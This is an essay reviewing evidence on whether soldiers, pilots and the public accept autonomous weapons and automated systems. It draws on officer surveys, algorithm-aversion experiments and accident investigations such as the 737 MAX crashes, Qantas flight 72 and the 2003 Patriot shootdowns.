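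Finnish officers think about autonomous weapons with their country's long border with Russia in mind. In *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen surveyed 134 officers on Finland's general staff course in 2023 and 2025, 69% of those invited. The officers rated six statements and could explain their ratings. They were asked to assume that the law permitted what each statement described and that other NATO members had approved something similar, which removed two common reasons for saying no.

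Officers responded to the statement that advanced AI could run precisely defined, limited military operations by itself, including giving orders to soldiers. Many said that AI should not make decisions that affect human lives, and several added that a human should always be responsible for lethal force. Some made exceptions, suggesting that an AI might as well give the order when there is practically no alternative to the action, or that AI could command autonomous systems but not people.

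Turunen and Keinonen sum up the officers as supporting AI in demanding military tasks provided that a human stays on the loop. But some of the officers go further and insist that humans must always have the last word, which sounds more like a human in the loop. Survey respondents can therefore widely agree on "human involvement" and still disagree about any particular weapon.

A second statement proposed limiting AI to routine data collection and monitoring. By autumn 2025 most answers instead favoured using AI as widely as possible, on the grounds that restrictions would only give the adversary an advantage. Sparrow predicted this kind of pressure in 2007. The officers still wanted humans to be responsible, and they wanted to understand how the AI reached its results.

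### Controllers who wanted a pilot overhead

Some people are not satisfied even when a human makes every decision. For *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies*, Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed about 450 American controllers, who direct air strikes near friendly troops, and observers, who help them find targets, in 2014 and early 2015. They asked respondents whether they would rather have an aircraft with a pilot on board or a drone that a crew flies from far away.

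When the enemy was close and the risk of hitting friendly troops was high, almost 90% of respondents preferred the crewed aircraft to the drone. The drone's crew and the controller on the ground already approve each strike, so the respondents wanted something that a human in the loop doesn't provide. Macdonald and Schneider attributed the preference to a desire for a pilot with "skin in the game", someone who shares at least some of the danger.

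Macdonald and Schneider (2018), in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, distinguished "confidence", the belief that a drone can do the job, from "trust", the willingness to use it, which is closer to reliance. They noted that they had studied the controllers' perceptions, not whether those perceptions were correct.

Critics offered less emotional explanations. Jon Askonas and Colby Howard suggested in War on the Rocks, a defence website, that the respondents may have had little experience of drones. Paul Scharre, in a reply published by his think tank, CNAS (2018), pointed to the narrow "soda straw" view from a drone's camera, which shows its crew less of the surroundings than a pilot sees from a cockpit. He argued that better drones could solve many of the problems.

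Macdonald and Schneider had tested the experience explanation and found little support for it. On average, only 20% of the strikes a respondent had controlled involved drones. Respondents with a larger share of drone strikes liked drones slightly more, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.308). Those who had talked more with drone crews were also more favourable, but that difference was not statistically significant either (p = 0.115). The survey was not an ideal test, because for security reasons it did not identify special operations controllers, the group with the most drone experience.

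*Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018) was the fiercest reply to the survey. Its writers included senior drone pilots, who had an interest in the result. They compared the survey with what controllers had done in combat. In the battle for Sirte in Libya, over 70% of Reaper drone strikes were "danger close", meaning near enough to friendly forces to put them at significant risk, and some landed within 25 metres of them. In Manbij, Syria, drones fired more than 300 missiles and made about 40% of the coalition's strikes. The drone pilots also objected to the survey's sample, because the observers in it are not certified to direct an air strike and about half of the Marine Corps' controllers are aircrew from crewed aircraft.

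The strike record shows that controllers were willing to use drones in the situation where the survey found the strongest preference against them. The preference may still have been real. A controller might prefer a pilot overhead but choose the drone because its missile has a smaller blast than a fighter's bomb, an advantage that Anderson and colleagues emphasise. Much of the fighting they cite also came after the survey, and attitudes may have changed by then. Even when nine people in ten hold a preference, they may not refuse to use the alternative.

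Studies of civilian pilots offer a weak parallel. AVweb's *Study Finds Collegiate Pilots Neutral on UAS Autonomy* reports that student pilots were about as willing to fly near fully autonomous drones as near remotely piloted ones, though the sample was too small for some of the comparisons. In an earlier study, from 2022, professional pilots were more willing to fly around highly automated air taxis with a pilot aboard than around those someone monitored from the ground, so where the human sits seems to matter to pilots as well.

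### The reasons they give

The most personal reason is fear of **friendly fire**, which explains the controllers' preference for crewed aircraft and the American soldiers' demand for a zero chance of being hit by their own weapon. The soldiers at the Armaments Center's exercises also expected that they would need to stay close to an AI weapon and watch it more carefully than an ordinary one. That would reduce the promised benefits, because the soldiers watching the weapon wouldn't be free for other work.

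**Harm to civilians** had the largest effect in Lushenko's experiment. Some of his officers treated it as a ratio, and one would accept civilian deaths if the technology saved at least as many American soldiers. Between 83% and 89% of the Australian cadets rated each of less harm to their own forces, to allies and to civilians as an important benefit, but fewer than 12% said the same about less harm to enemy combatants. Heyns objected to machines deciding to kill enemy fighters as well as civilians. The cadets' answers give little reason to think they shared his concern for enemy fighters, although reducing harm to an enemy is not quite the same as respecting his dignity.

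Soldiers' concerns about unreliability go well beyond bad judgement by the AI. American soldiers worried about batteries, bad weather, lost network connections, and machines that couldn't adapt to the unexpected. Mezzacappa and colleagues note that soldiers judge the whole weapon, including its weight and how easy it is to use. Among the Australians, more than 86% considered the risk of inaccurate targeting important, and 83% considered safety important. Requiring human approval may prevent a strike on the wrong target, but it can't prevent a flat battery, and a weapon that waits for approval over a radio link is more vulnerable to a lost connection.

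Blame ranks lower among respondents' concerns than the philosophical debate would suggest. Of the Australian cadets, 59.4% rated accountability an important risk, compared with 75.5% for loss of human control. Galliott and Wyatt suspect that the cadets worried more about a robot acting outside human control than about who would answer for it. The Finnish officers did stress responsibility, but as a principle about lethal force. In the answers that researchers report, few respondents say they fear being blamed themselves. Perhaps few people have this fear, or perhaps officers don't like to write it on a form. Lushenko found that officers who endorsed congressional approval for AI had higher trust, though the result was only marginally significant. This may hint at a fear of blame, since he suggests that such approval may shield commanders when things go wrong.

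**Loss of professional role** was the weakest of the five. The Australian cadets were less concerned about job displacement than about operational risks. Loss of command authority was important to 53.8% of them, and damage to unit cohesion to 45.4%. The cadets had not yet held a command, so they had less to lose than serving officers.

Most of these reasons depend on how well the weapon performs, so they should weaken if it improves. The exception is the principle that a human must be responsible for a killing, which the Finnish officers expressed most clearly.

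### How many would refuse outright

No survey here gives a firm count of people who would refuse absolutely. To get one, researchers would have to ask people whether they would still refuse if the weapon made fewer mistakes than a human.

The Australian figures provide the best rough limits on how many would refuse absolutely. About 11% of the cadets, calculated from the figures for each service, were flatly "unwilling" to deploy with a robot that made pre-programmed decisions about force. About 47% were unwilling or somewhat unwilling when the robot was fully autonomous. Someone who refused absolutely would not answer "somewhat unwilling", and even some of the flatly unwilling might change their minds after seeing the machine work. So the absolute refusers were probably a minority of the cadets, and perhaps a small one.

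| Survey | Closest thing to an absolute refusal | Sign of a conditional view |
|---|---|---|
| Mezzacappa and colleagues | Some said "never", with no count | Others required permission, a trigger pull or oversight |
| Galliott and Wyatt | At most about 47%, for full autonomy | 51.7% at least somewhat willing when force was pre-programmed |
| Lushenko | A few written comments, with no count | Trust rose with precision and fell with civilian casualties |
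| Turunen and Keinonen | Many opposed AI decisions affecting lives | Some allowed exceptions |
| Macdonald and Schneider | None measured | Almost 90% preferred a crewed aircraft when friendly troops were at risk |

All of these respondents were soldiers, officers or people training to be officers, and their answers are a poor guide to what doctors and nurses would accept. Friendly fire weighs heavily with soldiers but has no real equivalent in medicine, where blame may count for more. Acceptance also depends on the action. A doctor could reasonably let software renew a blood-pressure prescription but not stop a patient's treatment, and a survey question about "AI in medicine" would not distinguish between the two. Finding out how many clinicians would give up their sign-off for a particular decision would take separate surveys that specify the decision as carefully as the Australians specified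 their robots.

### Opinions about machines people have never used

Most of the military respondents were judging systems from descriptions. Galliott and Wyatt noticed that some of their cadets were reluctant to serve with robots that, as described, matched equipment the Australian forces already had, such as remotely operated gun turrets and the Phalanx gun. They doubted that the same cadets would refuse to deploy with a unit that used the real thing. If they were right, the word "robot" explains some of the reluctance. Mezzacappa and colleagues drew a similar lesson from their own survey. They want future respondents to use a system, or at least see it demonstrated, before answering questions about it, so that the answers depend less on "abstract theoretical speculations".

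The soldiers gave similar answers about what would change their minds. Those who would have to make decisions about a weapon most wanted to try it themselves in varied and difficult conditions. Next, they valued the word of other soldiers who had used it, and they also wanted test results from people with no stake in the product.

The Armaments Center has started to collect that kind of evidence. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes six events at which 114 soldiers used, watched or war-gamed with systems such as armed drones and a four-legged robot with a gun. At the live-fire event, the exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six operators managed to adjust its sights and complete a round of practice. Anyone who filled in a trust questionnaire after that day had just seen the equipment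 fail, so their answers mean something different from those of an officer at a war college who read about "maximum precision".

The questionnaire needs more work. When the team analysed the answers from three of the events, the items fell into four groups. One covered whether the device worked and followed the plan, another covered danger and negligence, and a third covered how the device compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense, and the team concluded that this version might not measure trust clearly.

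Even an accurate measure of trust would not necessarily predict what people do. Lushenko's article on an earlier survey, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), warned that officers can approve such technologies without trusting them. An officer may do so because of orders, because the enemy has the same technology, or because the other options are worse. A soldier who answers "never" on a peacetime survey could face the same pressures in war.

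## Experiments that give or withhold control

Researchers have tested whether people trust a machine less when they have no control over it. They gave everyone the same statistical model for predicting exam results but let only some people change its forecasts. Surveys about imagined machines can't show whether this happens with a machine people actually use. The experiments on weapons and surgery mostly vary whether a person or a machine makes the decision, so they are weaker evidence about operators who lose control of a machine they are using.

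### A model that people could adjust

In an earlier experiment, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that most people would use an algorithm they knew nothing about. After watching it make mistakes, many preferred a human's forecasts, even if they had also watched the human do worse. This is called algorithm aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), the researchers tested whether people would tolerate an algorithm's mistakes if they could correct some of them.

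In a university laboratory, 288 people used nine facts about each of 20 real high-school students to predict how the students had ranked on a maths test. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. The researchers told everyone that the model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average, and paid a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy. Three groups then had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own for all 20 students. These groups differed in how far they could change the model's forecasts if they chose them. A fourth group saw the forecasts and could use them as they liked. A follow-up with 816 people recruited online allowed smaller changes.

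| Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Chose the model, laboratory | Chose the model, online |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Replace 10 of the 20 | 73% | Not tested |
| Move each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Move each by up to 5 percentiles | Not tested | 71% |
| Move each by up to 2 percentiles | Not tested | 68% |

A little control made people much more willing to use the model, and giving them more made no detectable further difference. The limit of 2 percentiles was about a ninth of the model's average error, so anyone who spotted a bad forecast could hardly improve it. People with that limit moved the forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average.

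The people who could change the model's forecasts were also more accurate, but this was because more of them used the model. Their changes often made the forecasts worse.

In a supplementary experiment with about 2,000 people, some participants were offered an algorithm's forecasts and others were offered another person's. When participants could adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles, the share who chose to use them rose by about the same amount in both groups, from 46% to 69% for the algorithm's and from 21% to 41% for the other person's. Some of what looks like distrust of machines may therefore be a dislike of committing in advance to anyone else's judgement. An officer who won't hand a decision to software might be just as reluctant to hand it to another battery.

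### Reliance, satisfaction and confidence

Choosing the model is a measure of reliance, and people chose before they had used it. To find out how control affects people's opinion of a system, Dietvorst and colleagues required 818 other people to use the model for ten forecasts. Half had to accept its forecasts, a quarter could move each one by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could change them freely. All of them then rated the process before learning how well they had done.

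People who couldn't change anything were clearly less satisfied. They were only slightly less confident that the process had performed well, and that difference could have been chance (p = 0.196 compared with people who had the 10-percentile limit, and p = 0.093 compared with people who had no limit). Confidence is closer to trust than satisfaction is, so the ratings are good evidence that people dislike having no control, but weak evidence that it makes them trust the system less.

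A later result is more favourable to the claim about trust. All participants chose a method for ten more forecasts, and one option was to use the model's forecasts unchanged. About 30% of those who had been able to change its forecasts chose this option, compared with 12% of those who had not. By the end, the people who had started with some control also had more confidence in the model relative to themselves. Having control seems to have made people more willing to give it up. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that part of this instead arose because people who had only watched the model had made no forecasts of their own, so they had never found out how bad they were at forecasting.

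If the effect carried over to weapons, a crew that had held a veto for months and seldom found a good use for it might accept an automatic mode more readily than a crew given a gun it could not override from the first day. But an experiment about maths tests is weak evidence for this. Nothing lethal was at stake, only the forecaster could lose anything, and the online participants could earn a bonus of at most a dollar. Participants also knew the model's average error in advance, which the crew of a new weapon may not.

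In the last ten forecasts, people who changed the model's output freely were wrong by 20.3 percentiles on average, compared with 17.9 for those who could move it by no more than 10. Those who used the model's output unchanged were wrong by 18.2, and those who ignored it by 24.5. Participants had chosen these methods themselves, so the differences partly reflect who chose which method. Even so, the best results came from people who had little or no power over the model. Dietvorst and colleagues point out that this could change if forecasters knew something important that the model did not. Armies usually say that the person who approves a strike has such knowledge.

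### Surgery, parole and a missile strike

Fewer people are willing to leave a decision to a machine when somebody may die. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) had American and Canadian participants read short stories about a decision and rate how acceptable it was for the decision-maker to make it. Half read that a person made the decision, and half read that a computer did.

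In the military story, a drone over Baghdad detects a man in a crowded suburb who matches the description of a known terrorist. Either Colonel Jones or a computer called CompNet decides to fire, knowing that bystanders may be hurt. The missile misses the man and kills four children on their way to school. In the medical story, a doctor or a computer decides to operate on an injured child who will probably be paralysed without surgery. The operation has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents.

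| Decision and outcome | Person decides (1 to 5) | Computer decides (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving, no outcome given | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole, no outcome given | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Surgery, the child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Surgery, the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Missile strike, four children die | 2.97 | 1.69 |

In another version of the strike, the missile killed the terrorist and only slightly injured a few bystanders. Participants then thought better of both the colonel and the computer, but the gap between them did not change significantly. People still objected to the computer's decision when they knew it had turned out well, so they weren't objecting only because they expected it to make a worse one.

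A track record is stronger evidence than one good outcome, though, and it made a large difference. In another experiment, participants had to choose whether the doctor or the computer would decide on the child's operation. Only 7% chose the computer when both had a success rate of 75%, but 72% did when the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%. The other 28% chose the doctor despite an error rate five times as high, and some of them may have something like an absolute objection to letting a computer decide.

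But the effect disappeared when participants saw only one candidate. People who rated a computer with a 95% success rate found it no more acceptable than others found one with 75%, although they knew from the story that doctors averaged 75%. A soldier deciding whether to switch a gun to automatic mode is usually in the same position, because he has no second gun crew to compare it with.

Only one of these experiments offered an option resembling human approval of a machine's decision. Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide on the operation. Four chose the computer, 32 the doctor, and 64 the doctor after hearing the computer's recommendation. Lushenko's officers similarly favoured shared control. Bigman and Gray urge caution about their result, which doesn't show why the 64 chose as they did. They may have expected two opinions to be better than one, or wanted a person to make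 the final decision.

Bigman and Gray's explanation is that people don't think machines have the kind of mind a moral decision needs. Participants rated the computers lower on thinking and planning, and very low on the capacity to feel. These ratings statistically accounted for much of the gap in acceptability, though that kind of analysis can't establish a cause. When the researchers tried to make the medical computer seem more capable of feeling, by giving it an expressive voice and having it describe its emotions, listeners credited it with a little more feeling but did not find its decision significantly more acceptable.

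How people judge a machine's mind may also depend on what it decides. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* found that people generally saw less moral agency in an AI than in a human driver. The difference disappeared in one version, when both chose to save the person inside the car.

All these participants read a story as bystanders and were not asked to operate anything. The introduction to *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military decisions, similarly criticizes most earlier work for relying on brief encounters and on dilemmas with no intermediate options. One such option for Colonel Jones would presumably have been to wait for the man to leave the suburb.

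### A principle people hold and then relax

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people conducted early in 2026, with 1,000 in each of China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, ranging from studying satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units by itself, on a scale from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Everybody rated the same six uses, so this was not an experiment, and the researchers make no causal claims.

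The defence system came last in every country. But its average rating was below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. Respondents also said how far they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, and they agreed very strongly. These are the averages for four of the countries:

| Country | Agree that machines should never decide on life and death without human control (1 to 7) | AI suggests attack options during combat (1 to 7) | AI defence system destroys enemy units without human intervention (1 to 7) |
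|---|---|---|---|
| France | 6.12 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
| Germany | 6.17 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
| Italy | 6.14 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 4.45 | 3.89 |

Many of the people who endorsed the "never" principle must therefore have given a middling or favourable score to a system that appears to break it. Perhaps they pictured a gun shooting at vehicles or missiles, thought that switching the system on was enough human control, or hadn't noticed the conflict. Agreement with an absolute principle is a poor guide to how people will judge a particular weapon, especially one that defends somebody. Between a quarter and a third of respondents in these countries didn't rate the defence system, which is reasonable for people who have never seen one.

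People who held the principle more strongly were less favourable to the autonomous defence system, but their overall support for military AI was almost the same as other people's. The belief that AI benefits society predicted attitudes to that system about four times as strongly as the principle did (0.74 against −0.17 on the same standardised measure). Jungherr and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and they suspect that an offensive weapon would have drawn more opposition on principle.

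Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Anja Dahlmann ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what they told people about the risks of targeting errors, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a summary from the researchers' institute, Peace Research Center Prague, reports that people in all four countries responded similarly to the information about risk. The enemy's identity had no significant effect, and support for autonomous weapons was highest in China.

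The enemy's identity had no effect, which is useful to know because earlier American experiments often used terrorists as targets and may have inflated approval by doing so. The summary gives no sample or effect sizes, so readers can't tell from it how much of the opposition depends on the risk of error. The experiment also didn't vary whether a person had to approve the attack.

### Cadets who kept the decision

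Bystanders can have a view on whether a person should decide, but they don't experience making the decision with a machine involved. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (Salatino et al., 2025) studied military cadets in that position. According to the preprint, the cadets played drone operators who decided whether to attack, based on whether enemies were present and the risk of collateral damage. Only some trials posed a moral problem. The study examined whether an AI's own "moral behavior" would affect the cadets' choices and their *sense of agency*, the feeling of being the cause of what happens.

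Researchers measured agency explicitly, by asking people how responsible they felt, and implicitly, usually by having them estimate a time delay. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, another study of officer cadets, describes the implicit method. The cadet presses a key, a tone sounds 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later, and the cadet estimates the delay. People judge the delay to be shorter when they pressed the key voluntarily, so researchers treat a short estimate as a sign that someone feels in control of the result.

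In the drone task, the cadets' implicit sense of agency rose when the situation was morally difficult. But they reported less responsibility when they interacted with either of the study's two AIs. The AIs' behaviour also influenced the cadets' decisions.

The cadets were humans in the loop because they still decided whether to attack, but an AI's involvement made them feel less responsible. This fits an older finding by Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), who note in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* that dividing an action among several people along a chain of command spreads the responsibility between them. An AI that contributes to the decision may have the same effect as adding another person to the chain.

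This is a problem for anyone who, like Heyns, wants human approval so that somebody will feel the weight of each death, because the approval may remain while the feeling weakens. A court or a commander can still hold the operator responsible, so the drop matters more to the argument from dignity than to the argument from accountability. The experiment was also a simulation, and a cadet who has killed nobody may report responsibility differently from a drone operator who has.

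### Results, reassurance and blame

People might want control over a machine because they expect to improve its results, because control reassures them, or because it settles who will be to blame. These explanations predict different behaviour, and a few of the experiments can distinguish between them.

Dietvorst and colleagues found no difference between how much people valued being able to correct the machine by up to 10 percentiles and by up to 2. If people mainly wanted better results, they should have valued the larger limit more. Reassurance explains this finding better, and it also explains why people with control were more satisfied but not much more confident. The evidence isn't conclusive, because some participants may have overestimated what two percentiles could do. The bonus also fell in steps, so a small correction could occasionally have raised somebody's payment.

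When Bigman and Gray had people choose between a doctor and a computer, most switched to the computer once its record was visibly better, so results clearly mattered to them. People can care about results and also want reassurance. Someone may want a say over a machine that is roughly as good as a person, but give up that say when the machine is much better, if they can see the difference.

The effect of blame is harder to isolate. Fear of blame can't explain the exam forecasts, where no one was harmed or had to account for a mistake, so people can want control without it. Fear of blame may also lead people to give up control. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants decided how much money to give to somebody else and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave significantly less, and those who thought the AI more responsible were more likely to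 involve it. This is only a correlation, and some people may have decided that the AI was responsible after using it as an excuse. But it supports the suspicion that an operator who fears blame might prefer not to have control over the decision.

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports a study in which 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany read a version of Sparrow's case, the bombing of surrendering soldiers, with either a human pilot or an AI. The design is suited to testing whom people blame, but it varies the pilot and not the general's power to stop the attack. To separate blame from reassurance, an experimenter would have to give people the same control over the same machine and tell only half of them that they would have to defend their decisions afterwards.

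A token amount of control was therefore about as effective as a larger amount at getting people to use an imperfect system. This should worry anyone who relies on operators to reject unsafe designs. A manufacturer could persuade a crew to use a weapon by adding a control that reassures them without protecting anyone, and the crew's willingness to use it would not be evidence that the control worked.

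The comparison with weapons is limited because the forecasting experiments gave people control that was small but reliable. Participants knew exactly how far they could move a forecast, and their adjustments always took effect. None of the experiments described here gave people an override that failed when they needed it, or took a working one away from someone driving a car, guiding a robot or running a ventilator. Control over a missile also cannot always be given in small amounts. An operator might be able to shift the aim point slightly or delay the launch, but a veto has to stop the whole attack.

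## Accidents in which operators were shut out or overrode the machine

Researchers could not run an experiment that took a working override away from the pilot of an airliner full of passengers. Boeing unintentionally came close to doing this with the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes. Accident investigators can sometimes establish to the second what a machine did and what its operators could do about it. They have also reconstructed disasters in which people made the final decision and were wrong.

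### A trim system the pilots had not heard of

The MAX had bigger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was very high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor beside the nose showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS would push the nose down in an ordinary climb.

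Lion Air flight 610 hit the sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and all 189 people on board died, according to *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*, a notice from Australia's accident investigators, the ATSB. The Indonesian inquiry's report, KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), found that MCAS, a system Boeing had not disclosed to pilots, relied on data from a single faulty sensor.

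The crew could feel the nose getting heavier and see the trim wheels turning beside them, while also dealing with warnings about airspeed, altitude and a possible stall. Pulling back on the control column raised the nose for as long as they had the strength, but it didn't stop the trim. On earlier 737s, a hard pull cut off any nose-down trim. Boeing disabled that safeguard for MCAS because MCAS was supposed to act while a pilot was pulling the nose up.

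A thumb switch on the control column moved the stabiliser back, and MCAS paused while the pilot pressed it. About five seconds after he let go, MCAS could start again. The Lion Air crew went through this cycle more than 20 times.

The crew's remaining way to stop MCAS was a pair of cut-out switches on the centre console, which disconnected the trim motor so that the pilots could trim by turning a wheel by hand. Boeing had expected a crew to use them within seconds, as pilots train to do for runaway trim. In training, though, the trim usually runs without stopping. MCAS kept stopping and starting, and the crew didn't know that anything on the aircraft behaved like that. The MAX did not fully lock them out, but the switches were of little use to a crew that didn't connect them with the problem.

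Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board, Key.Aero reports. Boeing had sent information about MCAS to every airline with a MAX four months earlier, according to the NTSB, the US accident investigator. The crew should therefore have known more about MCAS.

The Ethiopian crew used the cut-out switches, but the aircraft was flying so fast, with its stabiliser so far out of position, that they couldn't turn the wheel by hand. FlightGlobal reports that the inquiry described "unbearable" forces and the captain calling "Put them up", apparently referring to the switches. Reconnecting the motor also reconnected MCAS, which commanded the nose down for a fourth time and put the aircraft into its final dive.

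Investigators still disagree about the causes. The Ethiopian inquiry concluded that false sensor data, not MCAS or poor training, started the accident. The NTSB thinks a bird probably knocked off part of the sensor. It also called the inquiry's finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading and wanted more analysis of what the pilots did. Whichever account is right, the cut-out switches worked but left the pilots with a manual control they could not move.

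In 2019 Boeing announced a redesign of MCAS. The software would act only if both sensors agreed, would act only once in response to a false reading, and could never move the stabiliser so far that the pilots couldn't counter it with the column. Boeing also promised better manuals and training. The redesign restored the pilots' authority by limiting how far MCAS could counteract their inputs. It did not require pilots to approve trim adjustments in advance, and it is hard to see why they would want to.

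The evidence on whether pilots trusted the aircraft afterwards is poor. The Southwest Airlines pilots' union sued Boeing in October 2019, accusing it of misleading pilots about the MAX. The lawsuit shows distrust of Boeing's honesty, which Wood would separate from distrust of a machine's performance. Pilots have flown the redesigned aircraft with passengers since December 2020, but airline pilots rarely choose which aircraft they fly, so this shows at most that they rely on it. Nobody seems to have published a survey comparing pilots' trust before and after the redesign.

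### Two seconds on Qantas flight 72

Pilots had even less power over an Airbus A330 that pitched down by itself on 7 October 2008, while cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the event to one of the three units that measure the aircraft's speed, altitude and angle to the air. The unit began sending short spikes of false values. Two minutes later, the flight-control computers reacted to false spikes in the angle readings as if the aircraft were close to a stall, and pushed the nose down.

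The computers had a filter against this kind of error. If one unit's reading suddenly jumped away from the others, they ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But a second spike that arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ran out could get through. The flyingpenguin blog post *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72* quotes the investigators' finding that the filter was generally very effective but could not handle spikes spaced this way.

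The crew had already lost the autopilot and were dealing with a stream of warnings, most of them false. On an A330, the pilot's sidestick sends a request to the computers, which move the control surfaces. The captain reported that when he pulled back, nothing seemed to happen at first. The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw people who weren't wearing seat belts against the ceiling, and at least 110 of the 303 passengers were hurt. A second dive followed (ATSB, 2009). The crew recovered from both and landed at Learmonth with no deaths.

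The pilots could not approve, stop or override what the computers did during those two seconds. A better override would probably not have spared the passengers, since few people could notice, understand and correct a dive in that time. Airbus changed the filter instead. According to Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive*, the investigators knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and the similar A340s, and never found out what triggered the false data.

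### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both of its crew.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Tornado had just started to descend towards its base and was at about 18,000 feet. Its path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars such as the battery's. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about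 a minute to decide, and they launched.

So people approved the shot that hit the Tornado. FlightGlobal (2004) describes the battery as operating in "autonomous mode", but the ministry uses "autonomous" to mean that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. Anyone who cites the incident as a case of a weapon firing without human approval has probably misunderstood the word. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

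The approval failed because the Patriot crew had almost nothing to check the label against. Patriot's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, although the crew needed to recognise only those that Iraq might have. The battery lacked the codes for one type of IFF. The Tornado should have responded to another, encrypted type, but its equipment had a fault, most likely in the power supply, and no cockpit warning alerted the aircrew. The battery also lacked full communications, so its crew couldn't see the wider air picture, which might have helped them recognise the aircraft as friendly.

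Automation bias means following a machine when other evidence shows it is wrong. The crew had little other evidence, so the term fits this case poorly, despite the resemblance. Their training also made them less likely to doubt the machine. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had practised on generic threats more than on false alarms. The Register (2004) repeats a description of the troops as inexperienced, but the ministry considered them fully trained.

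The British board of inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited to fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Waiting was the most useful thing a human in the loop could have done, but it would have killed the crew if the target had been a real missile, and the rules of engagement let them fire in self-defence. The board found those rules too weak to protect friendly aircraft.

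### The second Patriot shootdown, and what changed

On 2 April 2003, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The Register reports that he died instantly. Far less is publicly known about who approved this shot.

Paul Scharre, the analyst who replied to the survey of air controllers, has written that the operators believed a ballistic missile was coming and ordered the launchers made ready, a step short of firing. The system was in an automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. If he is right, the crew believed they could still decide whether to fire, and the machine did shut them out. But Scharre is an outside analyst who wrote later, so his account deserves less confidence than the official summary of the Tornado case.

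The British board's recommendations dealt mainly with aircraft and planning. The head of the RAF's Strike Command added that every aircraft should have its IFF checked after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning should work for every kind of IFF failure. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had operated largely automatically. That suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. The task force wanted operators to have more involvement and control, with software, displays and training to match. These changes differ from adding a second approval button, which the crew that shot down the Tornado would presumably have pressed too.

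### Told to climb and told to descend

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When two aircraft get too close, their units exchange signals and issue opposite instructions, one crew to climb and the other to descend. The pilots have to carry out the manoeuvre.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet were converging at the same altitude above Überlingen, in southern Germany. A Swiss air traffic controller noticed late. He was working alone, and technicians had switched off part of his equipment for maintenance.

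| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

One of the Tupolev's crew pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. They kept descending, and the 757's crew, obeying TCAS, descended too. The collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) from the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

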